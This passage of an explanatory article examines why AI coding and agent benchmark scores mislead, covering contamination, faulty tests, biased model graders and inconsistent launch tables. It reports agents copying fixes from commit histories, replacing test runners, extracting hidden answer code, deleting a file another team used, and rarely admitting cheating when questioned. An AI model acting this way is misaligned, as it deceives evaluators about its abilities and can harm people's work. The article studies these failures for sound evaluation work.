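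Smaller clues can prompt an agent to look for an existing solution. Jain reports that in a task based on a 2019 bug in the program jq, an agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq on its machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and became more inclined to search for the solution.

### Copied fixes on SWE-Bench Pro

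Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June 2026. The version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* confirms the removal but gives no reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

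The evidence for the copying itself is good. Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, picked 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at random, ran each model on them three times, and had an AI judge review the results. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each copied the fix from the history in more than 12% of the reviewed runs. Copying accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Gemini models copied the fix about 1% of the time, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

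With roughly 90 runs per model, 12% is only about 11 runs, and a model that copies 3% of the time could show no cases. Datacurve also had no human reviewers check the AI judge's verdicts. But Poolside and Cursor independently found the same leak, so the leak itself isn't in doubt.

The difference between companies didn't last. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol also looked up fixes in the history, and it did so far more often at higher effort. A clean result for one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor, or even about the same model at another effort level.

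Replacing SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE changed the ranking in Artificial Analysis' index. GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. Closing the leak may explain part of this, but DeepSWE's tasks are also different and longer, so the score changes don't measure how much the leak had helped Claude.

### How many points looking up answers adds

To measure the effect, Jain reran the models with the history removed and network access limited to a list of sites that supply software packages. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 at maximum effort fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 had the largest drop in the study, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

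Opus 4.8's score dropped much less than its rate of copying would suggest. The auditor classified 63% of its successful runs, or about 55% of all tasks, as having retrieved the fix, but sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14 points. The model could apparently solve about three-quarters of the tasks where it had copied the fix without doing so.

Scale AI's engineers, who maintain SWE-Bench Pro, found a similar pattern. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that an unnamed frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The other 114 account for 15.6 percentage points of its score on the 731 tasks. The paper also cites *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair of the benchmark, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures. Another 15 failures became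 passes, which gives some idea of how much results ordinarily vary between runs. If that comparison covered all 731 tasks, the net loss was about 23 percentage points.

This also helps reconcile Datacurve's result for Opus 4.6 with Cursor's. A model that copies 12% of the time but could solve most of those tasks without copying would lose only a few points in a sealed environment, and normal variation between runs could hide a loss that small.

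On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, the drops were smaller but still large enough to affect the ranking:

| Model (effort) | Standard environment | Sealed environment | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
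| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Composer 2.5 falls from second place to last, and Opus 4.6 rises from last to second. The lower four models have such similar scores in both columns that chance may explain some of the reordering. But subtracting the same amount from every model's score to correct for leakage would give the wrong order, because the correction ranges from almost nothing to 9 points.

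These drops don't measure cheating alone, because closing the network also prevents an agent from reading ordinary documentation, which a programmer could use. The size of the drop also depends on the prompt. Jain saw more attempts to find the answer when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping.

### OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified

Sealing the environment doesn't reveal what a model learned in training. In work published in February 2026, OpenAI tried to find out by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified.

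GPT-5 had the task's identifier, its description, the gold patch and the tests. It could prompt the other model for up to 15 turns, changing its approach each time. It could also write the first words of the other model's reply, which makes it harder for a model to decline. After each turn, a judge model rated the amount of new, task-specific information in the reply from "none" to "strong". When the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

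All three models reproduced gold patches or details of the task text for some tasks. Given only the identifier `django__django-11099`, Gemini 3 Flash described a bug that lets usernames end in a line break and wrote out the corrected pattern. GPT-5.2 was given a short hint about another Django bug, an unnecessary database query when the username is missing. It recalled that the fix also covers a missing password, which the hint didn't mention.

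The published example for Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence. The model recited a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy, but the fix deleted those lines. A model could have learned them from the old version of Astropy without training on the fix. The question also included the information that the fix stopped an automatic conversion, so removing the conversion code was an easy guess.

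The probe shows that all three labs' models had seen at least some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model recalled, so the results can't be used to rank the labs by contamination either. A model may also solve a task without using what it remembers, just as Opus 4.8 could solve most of the tasks whose fixes it copied. OpenAI says it found evidence that exposure makes success more likely, but doesn't estimate the effect in points. The 31 "almost impossible" tasks that GPT-5.2 solved account for 6.2 points on a set of 500, which hints at the scale, though the model may have guessed some of them and memory may also have helped on ordinary tasks.

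The same probe found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro partly for this reason. But the probe tested only what models remembered, and by May it was clear that agents could read the benchmark's answers during the test. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation after an audit of the tasks.

### An attempt to measure the effect of memory

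Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure the effect by disguising the code. They tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. First, human experts revealed each SWE-bench Verified task to a model piece by piece and checked whether the model supplied details they hadn't yet given. Every model showed clear signs of exposure on more than 65% of tasks and recalled part of the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

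They then rewrote the issue reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and replaced some of it with equivalent code. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The bug and the tests stayed the same. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming caused the largest drop of any single change.

Chen and colleagues tested whether scores dropped on SWE-bench Verified just because misleading names make code harder to follow. They applied the same disguise to tasks that people had created after the models' release. The models needed more steps but solved about as many tasks as before, so the disguise alone doesn't seem to explain the drop.

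The 6 to 14 points still include both memory of the particular fix, which a benchmark should exclude, and familiarity with the project, which an experienced Django programmer would also have and which helps in real work. More than 80% of the extra steps went into exploring the code, which suggests that familiarity accounts for much of the effect. The estimate also comes mostly from small, inexpensive models, and the strongest ones may depend less on memory, as they did on GSM1k's arithmetic problems.

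### What labs and evaluators do about it

#### Keeping answers out of training

Benchmark authors can put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in their files so that labs can search their training data for it and remove any file that contains it. OpenAI recommends that labs filter strictly for these strings and that authors password-protect their datasets.

Neither measure protects SWE-bench much. The canary marks the benchmark's own files, but the fix is also in the project's code. To keep a Django fix out of the training data, a lab would have to exclude every later version of Django, along with the release notes and discussions. A canary can also help an agent cheat, because the agent can search for it to find published copies of the task. Artificial Analysis tells its AI judge to treat a search for the canary string as a sign of cheating.

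#### Closing the test environment

On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI removes all repository history after the issue report and allows no network access. On SWE-Bench Pro, the Center for AI Safety hides the history and blocks five GitHub addresses, but warns that stronger models may find other ways around its protections. Anthropic's block on websites that discuss Humanity's Last Exam has the same weakness, because a blocklist covers only the copies the evaluator knows about.

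A list of permitted sites is safer. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the agent's machine can connect only to the model. Dan and colleagues found that the restriction stopped even a request that Gemini had disguised as traffic to the model. When they left the network open, 32 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 downloaded the project the task came from.

#### Reviewing the runs afterward

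Evaluators can't block internet access on a benchmark that tests web research, and some coding benchmarks allow it so that agents can work as they normally would. Evaluators can instead check what the agent did. Poolside used an AI judge to check all the runs in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, followed by a manual review, and found no significant cheating once it had removed the Git history.

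Artificial Analysis has an AI judge read every passing run on Terminal-Bench 4.1 and gives zero to any that obtained the answer from outside. An agent still passes if it reads a library's documentation and writes its own solution, or if it searches for the answer, finds nothing and works it out. For FrontierCode, simple rules catch clear cases, such as opening the original code change, and Claude Opus 5.5 judges doubtful ones, such as downloading from a copy of the project.

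Such reviews detect lookups better than memorized fixes, because a search leaves a command in the record, while a model that remembers a fix may simply write it. Comparing the model's patch with the gold patch can't show whether the model remembered it, because many fixes are short and obvious. For example, the Django username fix replaces one symbol in a pattern, and the issue report gives the correct version, so any good programmer would write the same patch.

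#### Testing on newer material

After GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI built a new version from flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, compared with 78.5% on the original.

The 61-point drop for Astra does not establish contamination, because recent flaws may also be harder to exploit. The GSM1k paper presents evidence that its new items are as hard as the old ones, but OpenAI presents none for its own. The comparison between models is more informative. Astra still beat Sol by 33.5 points on flaws that neither is likely to have seen in training, so exposure to old flaws can't be the whole reason for its lead.

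### How strict screening can make an honest lab look worse

A launch table usually has one score per model, and that score depends heavily on how the lab treats answers that the agent looked up. Cursor's data for Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro give three very different scores, the last calculated from the share of successful runs that copied an answer.

| Treatment of looked-up answers | Score |
|---|---|
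| Count them as solved | 87.1% |
| Seal the environment and rerun | 73.0% |
| Count them as failed | about 32% |

If two labs had equally good models but only one sealed the environment, that lab could appear 14 points behind. If it counted every copied answer as a failure, it could appear 55 points behind. Anyone who saw only the table would take the gap for a difference in ability.

The two strict treatments also measure different things. A sealed rerun estimates how many tasks the model can solve without the answer. Scoring copied answers as failures also penalizes the model for looking up answers, even on tasks it could have solved itself. This is reasonable for judging how an agent behaves, but it underestimates the model's programming ability. A lab could instead leave out the affected tasks, but agents probably look for help more often on hard tasks, so the remaining ones would be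 easier than average.

Labs that investigate contamination produce evidence against their own scores. Cursor published the 20.7-point drop for Composer 2.5 and no longer considers the model's standard score on SWE-Bench Pro reliable. A competitor that never ran the audit has no such drop to report. Cursor has a commercial interest in drawing attention to CursorBench, its own benchmark based on private code, but Jain's advice to state the test conditions alongside the score would help readers regardless. Publishing both the raw and the screened score would help more, because readers could compare labs that screen with labs that don't.

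### Private and newly written tests

A private test set keeps its tasks off the web and out of most training data. According to Scale Labs, SWE-Bench Pro has a private part made from startups' code, so neither the tasks nor the fixes are public. A large gap between a model's public and private scores could be a sign of contamination, but only if the two parts are equally hard.

The answers to private tasks can still be public. Artificial Analysis uses a version of FrontierCode with 132 unpublished tasks, but these are based on real open-source projects. An agent that recognizes the project can find the original change online, so the runs need an integrity check.

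Writing new tasks, as Datacurve did for DeepSWE, avoids contamination for a time. Epoch AI notes that agents work on the tasks without internet access, and their copy of each project lacks any later commit history. But Datacurve has published the full dataset and the records of the agents' runs, so models trained after May 2026 may have them in their training data. Contamination is therefore less likely to affect the DeepSWE score of GPT-5.5, which existed when the benchmark came out, than that of a model released a year later.

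Refreshing the tasks regularly extends the protection against contamination but makes scores from different dates harder to compare. Each new batch may also be small. Chen and colleagues point out that continually updated coding benchmarks are limited in size and in the kinds of problem they cover.

Keeping a benchmark private also prevents outsiders from checking it for mistakes. OpenAI, Datacurve and Scale AI could each report faults in SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks because they could read them. FrontierMath, most of which is unpublished, was more than a year old when its maintainers announced how many of its problems had errors. An evaluator with a private set can reduce the risk of undetected mistakes by giving a few independent reviewers access, but each additional reviewer makes a leak more likely.

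Running a commercial model on a private test also means sending the questions to the company's servers, which ARC Prize declined to do for Claude Fable 5. Refusing protects the test for future models, but the evaluator then has no score for the current one. An evaluator who does send the questions has to trust the lab not to learn from them, and so do readers of the score.

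## Faulty tasks and faulty grading

Grading errors can make a model's score wrong even if the model has never seen the answers. On MMLU, the answer key contained mistakes. On coding benchmarks, grading errors mostly come from the tests, which can reject a correct solution or accept an incomplete one.

SWE-bench and its successors take their tests from the code change that originally fixed the problem. The project's programmers wrote those tests to check their own fix, not every possible fix. OpenAI gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user asked for pylint's diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, which doesn't appear in the issue report. A solution that handles type hints correctly but gives its function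 another name fails with an import error before any test runs.

In one SymPy task, the tests check for fixes that the bug report doesn't mention. The function `nthroot_mod` finds values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it misses the solution x = 0. The original code change fixed this bug and two others, and the tests check all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the reported bug but failed the tests for the other two.

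Dan and colleagues describe a SWE-Bench Pro task from the flipt project whose tests are too lenient. The agent has to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse, but the tests check only how the cache handles errors, so one that never stores or returns anything would pass.

### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI's audit, published in February 2026, covered the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation, as in the pylint task. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention, as in the SymPy task. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

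The 59.4% is a share of the 138 tasks that o3 often failed, which makes it 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Because o3 solved those reliably, fewer of them probably have overly strict tests, but more of them could have overly lax ones, which make a task easier to pass. An audit of failures would miss these.

OpenAI's July audit of SWE-Bench Pro started with all 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken, based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In one review, AI agents repeatedly ran the tests and inspected the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers judged each task from its description, tests and gold patch before looking at the filter's analysis.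 They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

OpenAI summarized the result as about 30% and withdrew its February recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts leave out any faults in those tasks.

### Passing a broken task

The best score OpenAI cites for SWE-Bench Pro is 80.3%, or 587 of the 731 tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, 482 were sound. A model with that score must therefore have passed at least 105 broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. The table repeats the calculation for both reviews. Its fourth row gives the number of tasks whose main fault was lax tests, which an incomplete solution can pass.

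| | Agent review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Passes on broken tasks, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks with mainly lax tests | 30 | 69 |
| Passes still to explain, at least | 26 | 36 |

Lax tests could explain more than half of these passes, but not all. Some of the others may be good guesses. When a test accepts only one of several reasonable solutions, a model can still pass by happening to choose that one, and programming conventions often make the choice predictable. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) found SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests require an exact error message or a fixed order that the issue report doesn't specify. Nearly all the top agents passed them anyway.

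A model may also have learned the required detail in training, as GPT-5.2 had with Django's `edit_only` parameter, or it may copy the original fix from the project's history. And the reviewers may have judged some tasks too harshly, since the engineers counted 49 more broken tasks than the agent review did. OpenAI's figures don't show how much each explanation contributes.

The same calculation works for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI considered 82 of its 500 tasks flawed, so a model could solve at most 418 sound ones, or 83.6%. The Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (2026) cites a score of 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, which is 438 tasks, so at least 20 of the tasks it passed were among those 82. At scores this high, a lead of a few points may come from knowing or guessing what the tests require.

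### How much faulty tests change the ranking

Aggarwal and Hu estimated how many points models lose to overly strict tests. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models judged that a reasonable, correct fix could fail the tests. Among tasks that people had already labeled, this method caught 89% of the ones with overly strict tests. It wrongly flagged 4% of the tasks that were sound according to both people and agents' results. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro.

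They then had Opus 5.5 loosen the tests on the flagged Verified tasks and regraded 2,186 failed solutions from the leaderboard's top 30 entries. This time, 61% of the solutions passed. Each entry would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 points. An entry that gained the most could overtake one that had been 5 points ahead and gained the least.

These gains are probably too high. When the researchers had Opus 5.5 loosen the tests on tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions to those tasks passed too. Some of the 61% are therefore probably wrong solutions that passed only because the tests were looser.

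Stricter tests lower scores. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote additional tests for about half of SWE-bench Verified, to cover code that the original tests never ran and to catch plausible mistakes. The new tests rejected about one in five solutions that had passed the original tests. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Adding tests can also introduce the pylint problem. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation and found 53 in which their new tests depended on details of the original fix. They revised or removed those tests, but any they missed would make the drop look too large. Overly strict and overly lax tests partly cancel out in a total score, by an amount that differs between agents.

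#### Repairing the benchmark

Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks and discarded another 89. The total of 480 is nearly twice OpenAI's higher count, mainly because it includes smaller faults. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to grading files, such as scripts that ran many unrelated tests. In 141 of the 480, the main fault was that the tests required something the instructions didn't state.

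When engineers rewrote a task's instructions during the review, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its fix had to solve the new version from the text alone. The task stayed in the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a stronger check than asking a reviewer whether the instructions look clear, because it shows that someone can solve the task without knowing the answer.

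On the 642 tasks of the repaired version, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9%. The first two scores are too close to tell apart. Astra's deficit is larger than chance would explain. However, Astra ran in Codex at high effort and Opus 5 ran in Claude Code at xhigh, so these differences may also have contributed to the gap. With most of the faults gone, the benchmark was nearly saturated. Dan and colleagues also selected 51 hard tasks, on which scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%.

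#### Testing the grader with known answers

An evaluator can find some faults with little effort by grading a task's reference solution (the gold patch), which should always pass, and an empty patch, which should always fail. The Centre for Software Excellence ran the gold patches for SWE-bench Verified ten times, and they passed 98.56% of the time on average. For seven tasks, the gold patch failed in every run.

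FeatBench, a set of 156 tasks about adding features to software, did much worse. Its gold patches passed only 37% of the time, largely because of missing software and badly configured test environments. A first round of repairs raised GPT-5's score from 21.8% to 41.0%, with the model unchanged. Further repairs and the removal of one task raised the gold patches' pass rate to 99.8%.

This check wouldn't have caught the pylint fault, because the gold patch contains a function called `get_annotation`. Finding tests that are too strict requires a second correct solution, written by someone who hasn't seen the first.

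### What maintainers think of passing code

A project's maintainers might reject code that passes every test. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

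They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years earlier. They approved only 68% of these, so some rejections reflect differences in taste or changing standards. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 0.68. For example, a model with 34% of its patches approved would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were still about 24 points lower on average than the models' scores on the automated tests.

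Grading error explains only part of that gap. The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the bug or because they broke other code, which the tests should have caught. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, which SWE-bench isn't meant to measure. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the patch. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

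Grading by the maintainers' decisions could change how labs compare. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, and the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. The automated tests largely miss both differences. The study doesn't cover any model newer than Sonnet 4.5, so its 24-point gap may not apply to current models.

METR found few correct solutions that the tests had rejected. Maintainers reviewed a sample of failed patches covering 27 issues and found valid patches for only one. Differences between the samples could explain why this seems to conflict with the OpenAI audit. OpenAI looked at tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely to be the reason. METR's older models also failed many tasks because they couldn't solve them. With only 27 issues in METR's sample, the true share of issues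 with wrongly rejected patches could also be as high as about 18%.

### Models that grade other models

Tests can't judge a report, an email or a piece of medical advice, and expert graders are expensive, so evaluators often use another model as the grader. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several known biases of such graders, which tend to prefer the first of two answers, longer answers, confident answers and answers from their own family of models.

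The last of these biases matters most for comparing labs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured it on two benchmarks where a program can check each requirement, so the correct verdict is known. Some graders were more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass an answer that had failed a requirement if they had written it themselves. If such a grader wrongly passed 10% of other models' failures, it would pass more than 15% of its own. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations where the requirements call for judgment, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points.

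Using several graders reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it, possibly because strong models make similar mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, even between companies. A panel of leading models from three labs may therefore be less independent than it looks. The paper also cites evidence that panels of smaller models from different companies can reduce bias.

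An evaluator can measure a grader's errors by testing it on cases that people have already judged. Aggarwal and Hu tested both of their graders this way. GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly flagged 18% of the sound tasks as faulty, and Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 4%. When both graders had to agree before a task was flagged, the rate was still 4%, so adding GPT-6.1 Sol didn't reduce Opus 5.5's false flags in that test.

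### Agents that cheat

Agents can also exploit a weak grader. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that the task forbids or was never meant to allow. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. Examples include searching for a published answer and interfering with the scoring software.

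Some graders are easy to cheat. The original SWE-Bench Pro ran its tests on the same machine the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a script could get full marks without changing the project's code, by replacing the program that runs the tests. Their revised version copies the agent's changes to a clean machine before grading them.

Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models on 25 scenarios, each run several times. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that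 another team was using.

The uncertainty is considerable, with a 95% range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, but it is far too small to explain the gap between the highest and lowest cheating rates. The two Google models also differ in how often they cheat, so one model's rate can't be taken as the rate for the whole company.

These cheating rates can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks, because cheating depends on the task and the instructions. A high rate also doesn't mean that a model can't do the work. Gemini 3.8 Flash still solved 94.9% of the tasks on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, with network access blocked and grading done on a clean machine.

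#### What cheating does to a score

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. The average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% without the passes that involved cheating. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. Strict instructions against cheating reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs overall, but four models cheated more under at least one of the stricter prompts. Two evaluators who use different prompts could therefore measure different amounts of cheating by the same model on the same tasks.

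How evaluators count cheating can matter even more. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
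|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting the cheating as success would make Sol look far more capable than Opus 4.6. METR normally uses the first method, but considered none of the three figures robust. Leaving out the affected runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

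#### Catching it

Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't work reliably. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and that when questioned, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning either. AISI reviews the records of its published capability tests by hand, with help from an AI monitor that can miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, searched past tests with a review tool and had people confirm each case of successful cheating it found, but warns that the tool may have missed some.

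A low reported cheating rate can therefore mean that a model rarely cheats or that the evaluator rarely notices. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids part of this problem by planting shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks and using software to detect when an agent takes them. This makes the rates easier to compare between models, but evaluators still have to look for other loopholes.

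## Comparison tables in model announcements

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each released a model and reported its score on DeepSWE, Datacurve's set of 113 programming tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 67.4%. Marie (2026) compared the four launch tables in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* and argued against ranking the models by these scores, because each lab tested under its own conditions and disclosed only some of them.

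### Where rivals' scores come from

A lab usually tests its own model for a launch table and takes most of the other scores from elsewhere, though the table looks like the result of one experiment. Anthropic generally uses figures from the other developers or from public leaderboards, and sometimes runs the test itself. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation*, Google uses the developers' own figures by default, and it ran some tests itself where it found no published score. For Muse Spark 1.3, Meta chose the highest comparable figure from its own runs, leaderboards and developers' reports, according to Tenten's developer blog post *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026).

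A single table can combine scores from many sources, as OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra does. OpenAI gives no source for most of the Claude scores, but many of them match figures published elsewhere.

| Benchmark | Claude scores in OpenAI's table | Apparent source |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Fable 5.1 65.0%, Fable 5 63.8%, Opus 5 63.6% | Anthropic |
| DeepSWE | Fable 5.1 67.4% | Anthropic |
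| Terminal-Bench-Science | Fable 5.1 52.6% | Anthropic |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Fable 5 21.4%, Opus 5 30.0% | public leaderboard |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline set | Opus 5 70.2% | rerun by the benchmark's makers |
| HealthBench Professional | Fable 5.1 58.1%, Fable 5 60.9%, Opus 5 56.4% | rerun by OpenAI |

The Terminal-Bench-Science row combines scores from two sources. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 ten times on each task, while Terminal-Bench ran Opus 5 three times. This barely affects the comparison, because Anthropic's own figure for Opus 5 is 29.0%, a percentage point below the leaderboard's.

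Sources can also change after publication. Marie found that OpenAI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 row repeated Anthropic's scores of 42.0% for Fable 5 and 52.3% for Opus 5. OpenAI's page now lists 44.5% and 52.6%, so the company seems to have replaced the earlier scores. The 44.5% matches the public leaderboard.

Some important details are only in the footnotes. On two benchmarks, the scores in OpenAI's Fable columns come from the Mythos versions, which have fewer safeguards. On OpenAI's test with recent software flaws, the table lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 5.5%. According to a footnote, a limit of 300 turns lowered this score, and a run that hit fewer limits scored 11.5%.

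Copying can also create false differences between scores. On DeepSWE, OpenAI lists Opus 5 at 73.7%, while Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* lists it at 74.0%, as does Google, according to Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*. Datacurve's leaderboard page shows whole percentages, so Google and Meta probably copied "74%" and wrote it as "74.0%". In Google's table, Opus 5 therefore appears to lead Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.3 points, although the unrounded scores are practically equal.

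### One model, several scores

The four labs' tables give three different partial scores for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, the benchmark of long computer tasks.

| Table | Partial score | All checkpoints passed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75.4% | 39.6% | August release with later fixes |
| Google | 75.4% | – | copied from Anthropic, according to Marie |
| OpenAI | 70.2% | – | August release, offline tasks only |
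| Meta | 68.3% | 31.4% | labeled only "OSWorld 2.0" |

Anthropic's version of the benchmark included corrections its makers had issued since the August release and others Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic ran every task five times at maximum effort and warned that the results aren't directly comparable with scores on earlier releases. OpenAI used the official settings and, in a footnote, rejected Anthropic's "modified tasks and modified grading". Meta may have used an older release, since it launched Muse Spark 1.3 only a day after Anthropic published the new scores.

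Whether GPT-6 Astra is ahead of Opus 5 depends on which source is used for Opus 5's score. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is 2.4 points above Opus 5's score in OpenAI's table but would be 2.8 points below Anthropic's figure. OpenAI's comparison is fairer because both of its scores come from the same set of tasks. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 66.9%, which is 1.4 points behind Opus 5 in Meta's table but would be 8.5 points behind if Meta had copied Anthropic's figure, as Google did.

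The conflict is larger on AutomationBench, a benchmark of office work from the software company Zapier. Anthropic and OpenAI both list Opus 5 at 26.9%, while Meta lists it at 50.3%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic lists 19.6%, OpenAI 18.1% and Meta 46.7%. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* reports that scores typically vary within 1% between runs, so chance can't explain differences of this size.

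Meta probably used a more lenient scoring rule. Zapier's leaderboard uses private tasks and gives a model credit only if it meets every requirement of a task. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version on 657 private tasks, and its headline score is the share of objectives a model completes without breaking a rule. Fable 5 scored 48.6% on that version and about 17% on Zapier's. Meta's figures are in the higher range, although Meta could also have used the 600 tasks that Zapier publishes for research.

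Opus 5 scored higher than Sol in both tables, by 7.3 points in Anthropic's and 3.6 in Meta's. But comparing a score from one table with a score from the other can be misleading. Muse Spark 1.3's 49.6% in Meta's table is almost twice Opus 5's 26.9% in Anthropic's, yet Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Muse Spark 1.3 in Meta's table.

### Quoting a rival's score or rerunning the test

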